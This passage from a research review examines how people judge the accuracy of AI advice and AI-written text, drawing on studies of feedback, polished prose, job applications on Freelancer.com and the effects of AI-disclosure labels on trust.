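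The questionnaire results partly support this reading. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the adviser that was always right as wrong less often than the other (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), so they had noticed some difference. In the third, the ratings from students without feedback did not clearly differ on that question, although these students did rate the bad adviser as more deceptive.

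Students' low confidence in their own answers can't be the whole explanation. It could explain the second experiment, because a student who is only guessing may sensibly follow an adviser they doubt, but the students in the third were almost certain of their answers. The adviser's concessions can't explain much either. A student might well forgive an adviser that admits its mistake, but GPT-4.5 conceded in only about 8 per cent of all its conversations in the third experiment.

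A study could help decide between the explanations by starting with questions that people nearly always get right, so that an adviser's disagreement is real evidence that the adviser is unreliable. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work by Yaniv and Kleinberger, whose participants guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without any feedback. Someone who knows roughly when the American constitution was signed can tell that an adviser who says 1450 is unreliable on history. People may learn more from disagreement than these students did when the subject is an everyday one, because their confident beliefs are right more often there than on canoes and sourdough.

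Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. The adviser in the first experiment had instructions to mislead students, but they thought it about as likely that it had made honest errors. Someone who mistakes deliberate bias for ignorance may go on trusting the adviser on subjects it seems to know well.

### Distrust that does not reduce influence

The students in the first experiment rated the bad adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice 61 per cent of the time. Psychologists at City St George's, University of London, reported a similar gap between attitude and behaviour in decisions about money. More than 1,250 people took part in their experiments, according to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report on the study.

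Participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser, and could revise their choice. They gave AI and human advice equal weight, whatever their attitude to AI. Musso and Kappes (2023) had similar results in two earlier studies from the same university, in which 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game and 578 people played 26 rounds.

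The City researchers compare this to learning styles, where a person may prefer to watch a video but learn more from a text. A less surprising explanation is that someone who would rather have a human adviser may still think the AI's advice is decent, and so have no reason to ignore it.

Other experiments suggest that distrust affects whom people choose as an adviser more than how they treat advice they have already read. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), which reports three experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were happier with them. When they could choose their adviser, most still chose the professional. Verdickt (2024), in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, reports the opposite result for following advice, but the 3,600 Americans in that study only imagined receiving it,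 so they had little to go on except their opinion of that kind of adviser.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested the influence of plainly bad AI advice. Participants chose between two invented index funds, one of which was strictly better. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest, even though this gave participants a more specific reason for distrust than a general dislike of AI.

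### Which tasks give feedback

Jones and colleagues gave people either an authoritative answer within seconds or nothing. Most real tasks fall somewhere in between. Directions to a restaurant are close to the first case, since a traveller who ends up at a car park knows the directions were wrong. A spreadsheet formula is also close to it if the user already knows what the column should total. Code gives quick feedback when it crashes, but a program that runs and produces a slightly wrong figure may give none for months.

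Investment advice gives plenty of feedback, but much of it is noise because good advice can lose money in a bad month. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* found that seeing interim results distracted people from the quality of the recommendations. People can also draw the wrong lesson from an accurate record. Across the five studies (1,351 people) in *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. For example, an adviser that earns you £1 more than its rival in nine months out of ten and £20 less in the tenth leaves you £11 worse off over the ten months.

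Users get no feedback on the accuracy of a summary of a long report unless they go back to the report, which the summary was meant to spare them. The same is true of most background facts in an essay, a translation into a language the user can't read, and an explanation of what a contract means, at least until there is a dispute. Users also count errors they don't notice as successes, so the assistant's record appears to keep improving while they learn nothing about its accuracy.

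## Why can polished writing look accurate when it is not?

Readers who can't check an answer, and never learn whether it was right, tend to infer from clear prose and specific details that the writer knew the subject. This used to be a fair inference, since someone who writes clearly about tax law has usually had to learn some, but an LLM can write just as clearly about a tax rule that doesn't exist.

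### Judging quality from cues

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Someone evaluating a report's accuracy, for example, sees only cues, which are visible features such as its grammar and references, and combines them into a judgement. The report's quality affects these cues, and a cue's validity is how well it predicts that quality.

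A judgement can be poor because the cues have low validity, or because the evaluator uses good cues badly. In 1964 other psychologists separated these faults in an equation. It needs ratings of many reports whose true quality someone has established. A researcher fits one linear regression that predicts quality from the cues, and another that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the same cues. Then:

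$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r$ | Correlation between the evaluator's ratings and actual quality |
| $R_e$ | Correlation between quality and the first regression's predictions, or how much the cues reveal at best |
| $R_s$ | Correlation between the ratings and the second regression's predictions, or how consistently the evaluator weighs the cues |
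| $G$ | Correlation between the two sets of predictions, which is high when the evaluator gives the cues the right relative weights |
| $C$ | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained |

$C$ is above zero when the evaluator picks up something about quality that isn't among the cues, for instance by redoing a calculation.

Suppose an editor judges reports by their prose, formatting and how specific their references look, and never checks anything, so $C$ is 0. The cues are fairly informative ($R_e$ = 0.6), and the editor applies them consistently ($R_s$ = 0.8) and with nearly the right weights ($G$ = 0.9). The editor's ratings then correlate with quality at 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43.

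Now the authors start using an LLM, which gives both good and bad reports clean prose and neat formatting. The cues become much less informative, and $R_e$ falls to 0.2. The editor still gives most weight to prose, which was the best cue and is now one of the worst, so $G$ falls to 0.5. The editor's consistency stays at 0.8, so the correlation drops to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. The editor may notice only that the reports seem to have improved.

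Learning the new weights would bring $G$ back to 0.9 but raise the correlation only from 0.08 to 0.14. Even an editor with perfect weights and perfect consistency couldn't get above 0.2 from these cues. Verifying some of the figures in each report would help more. If that raised $C$ to 0.5, the second half of the equation would add 0.29 to the original 0.08, for a correlation of 0.37.

### Why readers reward polish

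People respond to some cues without deciding to, including processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones, although the colour had nothing to do with whether a statement was true. Fluency can still be a reasonable cue in ordinary life, because familiar statements are easier to process and people probably hear "Paris is in France" more often than any false alternative.

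Confident wording also makes people more likely to believe a claim, as Steyvers and colleagues found with chatbots. In a 2007 experiment on court testimony, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that people considered a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until they learned that the witness had got a detail wrong. The error then reduced credibility more if the witness had been sure of that detail, and the hesitant witness could end up more credible. Confidence is therefore risky for a witness facing cross-examination, but a chatbot's user often never discovers the error, so the confident tone doesn't reduce their trust.

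Some cues concern the source rather than the text. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more objective, accurate or secure than people. In 2019 Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people book a flight through an online agent that appeared to be either a human or a machine. People were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine, and the difference came from those who already believed strongly in the rule. The experiment concerned privacy, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people believe a machine's statements. Readers also can't apply the heuristic to a chatbot's paragraph in a report signed by a colleague if they don't know that a machine wrote it.

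Asking people to rate accuracy separately from style may not stop them from mistaking polish for accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored anonymous LLM answers over three rounds and often confused criteria that were meant to be distinct, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it is hard to tell which caused this shift.

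These habits fit earlier results in which people believed longer explanations more and padded peer reviews earned higher scores. The habits do more harm now that polished writing is easy to produce. Developers also train LLMs partly on people's ratings, which may push the models towards whatever readers rate highly.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientific papers offer a large-scale test of whether LLMs have changed what good writing reveals about the research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. They came from three repositories that together cover most of the sciences. The analysis of writing uses a smaller set of about 264,000 manuscripts from 2023 onwards.

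The researchers measured the complexity of each abstract with a standard readability formula, reversed so that harder text scores higher:

$$\text{complexity} = 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 206.835$$

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34. Raising the average to 2.0 syllables per word lifts the score to −17. The author would have to add nearly 17 words to each sentence to get the same rise, so in practice the score depends heavily on word length.

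Among papers with no sign of LLM help, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among papers with signs of LLM help, those with more complex abstracts were less likely to. This reversal occurred in all three repositories. Kusumegi and colleagues also found it for syllables per word and for promotional language, but much less clearly for sentence length.

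In the lens model, an evaluator with a single cue has a $G$ of either 1 or −1, depending on whether they interpret the cue in the right direction. A reader who kept rewarding complex prose in the LLM-assisted papers would have had a $G$ of −1 and would have done better to ignore the prose.

"Polished" can mean easy to read or learned-sounding. LLM-assisted abstracts were, on average, more complex than the others, and so harder to read by this formula. If their style made them more credible, it was probably because they sounded learned rather than because they were easy to process, so the fluency experiments may not explain the effect.

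How much the reversal means depends partly on the detector. Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite thousands of abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the words in the originals with those in the rewrites. They used the differences to estimate what share of each later abstract an LLM had modified, and usually counted a paper as LLM-assisted if the share was above 10 per cent. Their estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but at only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another academic method.

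The detector examines only abstracts, and it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the LLM's text. Those authors are counted as working without an LLM, which leaves mostly authors who kept the LLM's wording in the detected group. Within that group, a high complexity score may partly measure how much of the abstract the LLM wrote and how little anyone revised it. The reversal could then mostly reflect careless authors. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that LLMs caused it.

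Publication is also an imperfect measure of merit. A preprint from April 2024 had only weeks to get through peer review, although the result held when the researchers controlled for the month of posting and the field. They found the same pattern in 28,000 reviews of 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Every paper in that sample had review scores, whether or not it was accepted, so publication delays are unlikely to explain the result.

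But both outcomes were judgments by reviewers who had read the prose. They might have marked down good research because they had come to dislike anything that sounded like ChatGPT. Or the papers might have been weak, in which case the writing didn't fool the reviewers. Either way, the study is better evidence that complex writing stopped predicting expert approval than that it deceived the experts. Reviewers may find weak papers harder to spot as the number of papers grows. Authors who began using LLMs increased their output by 36 to 60 per cent relative to similar authors who didn't, depending on the repository.

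### Why a good letter used to mean something

A better test would compare writing with an outcome that depends less on how the writing reads. Job applications come closer to this, since an employer eventually finds out how well a new hire works. Applications also help explain why polish was ever a valid cue.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence proposed that an action can reveal a person's ability if it costs able people less than others, an idea called costly signalling. Spence's example was education, but a cover letter works the same way. Suppose tailoring a cover letter to a job raises a freelancer's expected earnings by a dollar. A good programmer sees at once what the job needs and writes the letter in a minute, which costs her 50 cents of her time. A weak programmer needs four minutes to write something equally relevant, which costs him two dollars, so he sends his standard letter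 instead. An employer who receives a tailored letter can therefore infer that the sender is probably good, even if the letter contains no other useful information.

Once AI can write the letter for a cent, both programmers send one. Both letters may be entirely true and better written than before, but they no longer help the employer tell the programmers apart.

Two groups of economists tested this idea with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief proposal. Employers there have little time to investigate each applicant. Anaïs Galdin, one of the economists, says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that they get around 60 applications within a few minutes. In April 2023 the site gave freelancers on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a tailored proposal in one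 click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and July 2024. They had an LLM, Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. On a small sample, the LLM agreed with a human reader at least as closely as two human readers agreed with each other.

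Before ChatGPT, the scores fit Spence's theory. Freelancers spent an average of only a minute and a half on an application, but those who spent longer got higher scores, and the same freelancer scored higher when she spent longer. For jobs that paid between $30 and $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Among freelancers who were hired, those who scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

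In the last months of the data, from late March 2024, the scores no longer predicted five-star work. The later sample is smaller (1,659 hired freelancers, compared with 8,185), but its margin of error is narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. Time spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before. But employers could no longer judge that time from the proposal, because among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

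The proposals' average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and to 11.9 for those written with the tool, but scores also varied more than before. Employers could still see which proposals were more closely tailored, though tailoring was now a poor predictor of who would do good work.

Employers adjusted, but apparently not enough. They still valued a proposal one standard deviation better at $14.85, down 42 per cent, even though proposal quality by then barely predicted five-star work, if at all. They may have had other reasons to like a tailored proposal, such as expecting the freelancer to be easy to deal with. Five-star ratings are also employers' own opinions, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Still, we would expect this gap if credibility falls more slowly than the accuracy of the cues people use to judge it.

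### How employers reacted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at employers, using data on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. They measured how well a cover letter was tailored to a job post by how many distinctive words the two shared. A letter could score very well by restating the post, and one that did so opened by describing the employer's own needs.

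The tool gave the most help to freelancers who had previously written the most generic letters, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Few of them improved on the tool's drafts, and they sent more than three-quarters of the letters written with it within a minute of clicking to use it.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52 per cent. Before it, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of a callback by only about half a percentage point, from a base of around 7 per cent. Afterwards, the same difference raised it by about a quarter of a point.

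Only 17 per cent of letters after the launch used the tool, but employers also discounted letters written without it. The link fell by 70 per cent for letters that used the tool and by 36 per cent for the rest. Freelancers who still wrote every letter without AI got less credit for it because of what other people were doing. Some of the 36 per cent fall may be due to freelancers who used ChatGPT elsewhere, which the researchers couldn't observe. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the tool, and there was no comparable market without either, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the tool.

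The decline began in the first month. It was 51 per cent among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch and 29 per cent among the others. Employers seldom hire often enough on Freelancer.com to learn from results, so Cui and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones knew what applications used to look like. If so, these employers adjusted their trust without feedback on accuracy, which is unusual. The sudden increase in good letters may have made them suspicious.

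Employers relied more on reputation instead, and the link between callbacks and a freelancer's record on the site grew by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no clear change in wages, in the share of jobs that employers filled or in the share that freelancers completed.

Galdin and Silbert estimate that, without informative letters, employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These percentages come from a simulation in which written applications reveal nothing about ability, and they depend on an estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only 3 per cent of the differences in ability. If that estimate is right, employers replaced increasingly uninformative letters with another weak signal, and the work could have become somewhat worse while the completion rate stayed stable. If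 reputation is more informative, employers may have lost little.

Newcomers have no reputation to rely on, and they made up 84 per cent of the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's later sample. Kusumegi and colleagues similarly worry that science editors who can't learn much from the writing may look at the author's university instead.

### When AI help makes a signal clearer

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) argues that whether AI makes writing less informative depends on who gains more from its help, experts or novices. The table illustrates this with invented scores for how impressive a pitch looks.

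| | Expert | Novice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language, without AI | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Writing in their first language, with AI | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing in a second language, without AI | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Writing in a second language, with AI | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

AI makes every pitch look better. When people write in their first language, AI helps novices more than experts, so employers find it harder to tell them apart. When people write in English as a second language, AI lets experts show knowledge that their poor English had hidden. It improves novices' English too, but they have less knowledge to show.

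Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then estimated the writers' expertise, which the researchers knew from the writers' backgrounds. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent overall. But it made evaluators more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because in that group it helped experts considerably more than novices. Evaluators also became 6 to 9 per cent more eager to get costlier information, such as background checks.

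An increase of 4 to 9 per cent is compatible with a fall of 52 per cent because the two measure different things. When a signal is weak, losing most of its information raises errors only modestly. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, an evaluator who makes the best use of a signal has an average squared error proportional to $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the signal and expertise. If the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.08, as in the editor's case, this quantity would rise from 0.81 to 0.99, and the typical error would grow by only about 11 per cent. The editor would have lost nearly all the information in the cues, but the error would grow little because the cues didn't reveal much to begin with.

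Under the model, AI could also improve evaluators' accuracy by helping novices so much that their pitches become more polished than experts'. An evaluator who knew this could treat polish as a warning. This would be hard to do with scientific papers, because complex prose was a bad sign only in the LLM-assisted ones, and reviewers can't reliably tell which those are.

Better writing doesn't always impress evaluators. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two field experiments on cover letters. The experiments used the free version of ChatGPT 3.5, according to *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a university newsletter item from SUFE. The LLM improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, and reduced grammatical errors, but it used longer words that made the text less readable. The applicants did not get more interviews.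 Most of the improvement was in the standardised parts of the letter, which had little influence on recruiters.

This result may not last, because newer models can probably improve the influential parts too. When recruiters learned that applicants had used an LLM, they valued good human-written letters more.

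## Does knowing that AI was used change how work is judged?

The employers on Freelancer.com couldn't see which proposals came from the site's AI tool. Most experiments find that when evaluators know or think that someone used AI, they mark the work down a little. Doing so helps them judge the work accurately only if AI use predicts errors.

### One text, several stated authors

A reader who rates an AI-written article below a human-written one may be reacting to the writing or to the knowledge of who wrote it. A label-swap experiment separates the two by giving all readers the same text and telling some, chosen at random, that a person wrote it and the others that AI did. A difference in the average ratings then can't come from the quality of the text. Hovland and Weiss used this design when they attributed the same article to Oppenheimer for some readers and to Pravda for others.

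The reverse design omits the label and varies the text, which shows how AI changes the writing itself. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) argues that researchers should separate this question from the effect of the label. In its experiment, unlabeled AI-altered posts received no penalty.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, varied both who wrote the headlines and how they were labeled. In 2023 they showed almost 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. Each story had one headline written by a human and one by ChatGPT 3.5, and each reader saw one of the two. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points. Labeling false headlines as false lowered the ratings by 9.33 points, so readers didn't take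 "AI-generated" to mean "false".

Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its accuracy rating by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The penalty was about the same for true and false headlines, and for ChatGPT's headlines and human ones that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Without labels, readers had rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, so the label cancelled almost all of that advantage.

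A uniform penalty like this changes response bias but not discrimination. Readers in the unlabelled group rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones, and subtracting 0.2 points from both leaves that gap unchanged.

The lenient evaluator in the signal detection example accepts 80 per cent of correct outputs and 40 per cent of incorrect ones. A label that lowers both $z$ values by 0.5 cuts these rates to 63 and 23 per cent. If 70 of 100 outputs are correct, the evaluator's errors rise from 26 to about 32. If only 30 are correct, they fall from 34 to about 27. In both cases $d'$ stays the same, so the label hasn't made the evaluator any better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

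### How large and how general the penalty is

Many of these experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may not react as the wider public does. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random national sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024, the participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. This label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The penalty shrank when people first read a short explanation of what generative AI can do, although the researchers had expected it to grow.

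Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find a small effect. Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* reviewed 30 experiments and found that news lost a little credibility when readers believed a machine had written it. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 more recent studies of AI and human labels on news and also found a small penalty, which was larger when a person had actually written the article. If that difference holds up, a journalist whose work gets an AI label by mistake loses more than a publisher whose AI label is correct.

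Some judgements don't change when people know AI was used. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written political messages under different labels. According to the news site PsyPost, the messages shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by about ten points whatever the label. Similarly, the label in Wang and colleagues' experiment reduced people's interest in basic income but not their support for it. Labels affect belief in facts more than opinions about policy, perhaps because readers can weigh an argument without trusting whoever made it.

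Labelling some items can also affect belief in the unlabelled ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people judged whether the claims in social media posts were true, and some saw labels on the AI-generated images. Those who saw labels believed claims with AI images less often, whether the claims were true or false, and believed false claims with human-made images more often. Response bias across all the posts didn't change, because greater belief in some unlabelled posts offset the doubt about labelled ones. Readers seem to have treated a label about the image as information about the claim. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect on unlabelled headlines and didn't find one.

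### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 experiment in which 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending the fear of snakes because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers gave each participant one of four accounts of who had written them, or no account. At the end, participants also rated their trust in the commenter. Both ratings used five-point scales.

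| Stated author | Trust in the commenter | Logic of sound comments | Logic of fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 2.93 | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Not stated | 2.83 | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

Participants' trust was 0.76 points higher with the human label than with the AI label. On this evidence, the gap is better described as a "human bonus" than an "AI penalty". Trust was lowest when participants were told nothing about the author, and the human label raised it by 0.86 points from there. The difference between the AI label and no label could easily be chance. An earlier finding by Zhang and Gosline, as described in *LLM or Human?* (2026), also supports this reading. People rated AI-written advertisements above human ones,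 and disclosure narrowed the gap because of a bias in favour of people.

This argument assumes that readers without a label have no view about the author. If they suspected AI anyway, the unlabelled group was in effect a second AI group, and the penalty could be genuine. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about where research abstracts came from when there was no disclosure. Disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. But Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found that people didn't suspect AI behind an unlabelled, professional-looking public health message. Altay and Gilardi also concluded that readers of unlabelled headlines in 2023 assumed a human author. The default assumption probably depends on the kind of text, and it may well have changed since 2023. Researchers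 could settle this in each experiment by asking the unlabelled group who they thought had written the text.

Trust may also have been low in the unlabelled group because of the arguments themselves. Participants rated the commenter after reading 16 bad arguments, and those who saw no label had marked those arguments down most, so they had good reason to distrust whoever wrote them.

The labels in this experiment affected discrimination as well as response bias. Participants rated sound comments about the same under every label, but they rated fallacious comments much higher under the two labels that put a human first. The gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments, which measures discrimination, fell from 1.47 points without a label to 0.42 with the human label, but only to 1.28 with the AI label. Participants who saw either of the human-first labels also finished in about 25 minutes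 instead of 28, so they may have read less carefully.

These differences are several times larger than those in the headline experiments, and few comment threads have fallacies in half their comments, so the result needs to be replicated. Nahar and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the comments, and the label hardly changed their ratings. But none of the three models rated sound and fallacious comments as far apart as the people who saw no label did.

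### Judging the text and judging the person

Part of the penalty comes from what readers think "AI-generated" means. In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi defined the term for some of them. The label had no detectable effect on readers who were told it meant that AI had only improved a journalist's style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings among readers who were told it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about as much among readers given no definition. Readers apparently assume that nobody supervised the AI unless they are told otherwise.

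Such reassurance works less well when people judge a person instead of a text. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on trust in professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who disclosed that they had used AI, and disclosure reduced trust in every one. Students trusted a professor who used AI for grading 16 per cent less, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust still fell when the person explained that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. The drop was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

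Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see the behaviour as proper for someone in that role. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, disclosure lowered trust by making people seem less typical of their role, less committed and less authentic. In an experiment by Rae, summarised in *LLM or Human?*, readers trusted the quality of the content equally whatever the label, but they thought the creator less qualified and less hard-working if they believed AI had helped.

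It is hard to tell from these results whether a 16 per cent fall in trust is too large, too small or right. A student may trust a professor less because AI grading is unreliable, which researchers could check, or because she expected him to read her essay himself, which has nothing to do with errors.

When readers don't know AI was used, the effect is almost the opposite. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced a version of each paragraph for the writer to edit and approve. Other people, who did not know AI was involved, rated both versions on scales from 0 to 100. They found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and their writers 7.8 points more confident. They also thought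 the writers were better educated. Both versions came from the same person, so the AI made the writer seem more competent without changing their actual competence.

Another 802 readers each received 20 pence per round and could pass some of it to a paragraph's writer. The writer would get three times that amount and decide how much to send back, so passing money on was a sign of trust. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across and 0.58 pence where it had changed this little.

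Röttger and colleagues also found that AI raised apparent confidence most for the writers who sounded least confident, by 18.3 points for a writer near the bottom of the range and 2.6 for one near the top. A reader who knows about the AI help could reasonably discount some of that gain. But the same discount for everyone who discloses AI use would be too small for the first writer and too large for the second.

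People who use AI to write therefore gain credibility if nobody knows and lose it if they admit it, so they have an incentive to keep quiet. But they risk being exposed, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. Long's experiment with 1,500 people found a similar trade-off for the public health message. Disclosing the AI at the start made the message less credible, and people retained 17 per cent less of it, but the institution's own credibility survived. Revealing it afterwards badly damaged trust in the institution. If the health advice was sound, disclosing the AI at the start did some harm, because people remembered less of the advice.

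### Reviewers on the lookout for AI

Experts can also judge work more harshly when they know AI may have been used. Livaudais and Iourovitski tested this in *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing. In 2024, they had 73 meta-reviewers (people who assess peer reviews) score reviews of papers in physics, mathematics and machine learning from 0 to 5. Humans wrote some of the reviews, AI systems wrote others, and the two wrote the rest together. The half of the meta-reviewers who knew that AI might be involved gave an average score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others.

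That is a large difference for this scale. The averages for the different kinds of review ranged only from 3.1 for GPT-4 alone to 4.2 for the best combination of human and AI, so the warning's effect was more than half the size of that gap. The warning probably made meta-reviewers harsher towards reviews in general, including human ones, rather than helping them spot the AI reviews, which they identified with only 39 per cent accuracy.

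The two groups differed in more than whether they knew AI was used, though. The informed group also had to pick out the AI-generated reviews, and people looking for signs of AI will probably read less charitably. The analysis didn't account for several reviews being of the same paper, which can make chance differences look more reliable than they are. There was no independent standard of review quality, so nobody can tell whether 3.0 or 3.7 was more accurate.

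Both authors work for Symby Labs, which is developing Symby, an AI tool for scientific evaluation. Reviews by humans using Symby received the 4.2. The authors say that the version they tested is not for sale but that related work may lead to commercial products. They therefore have a reason to show that AI reviews are good and that prejudice holds such reviews back, although this doesn't make the result wrong.

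### When a label improves accuracy

Label-swap experiments are poorly suited to showing the benefits of labels. Because the text is the same under each label, the label provides no information about the text's quality, and any reaction to the label looks like bias. Outside the laboratory, AI use may predict errors, in which case a reader who ignores it is ignoring relevant evidence.

Suppose a newspaper receives 100 reports by people, 90 of them correct, and 100 by an AI system, 70 of them correct. An editor who can't judge the content and always trusts the human reports more would have an AUC of 0.66, which is better than the 0.59 to 0.60 that lay readers achieved by reading AI answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. If both sources are right 80 times in 100, the same habit gives an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. If the AI is right 90 times and the people 70, the AUC is 0.34,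 and the editor would do better to trust the AI reports more. The best models now beat most people at some tasks, so how an AI label should affect trust depends on the subject.

Labels also depend on people disclosing AI use honestly. If half of the AI reports in the first case are unlabeled, the editor's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.58. Penalizing disclosure makes people more likely to conceal AI use, so if readers penalize labeled work heavily, the label may become less informative over time.

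Within the pile of AI reports, the editor can't use the label to separate the 70 good ones from the 30 bad ones, because all of them carry it. The label may still help the editor tell them apart indirectly, by changing how the editor reads other cues. A reviewer who knew which of Kusumegi and colleagues' papers were LLM-assisted could treat complex prose as a bad sign in those alone. An employer on Freelancer.com who knew that a proposal came from the site's tool could stop giving credit for how well it matched the job post. The readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments had no such cue to reweigh, and they lowered every rating.

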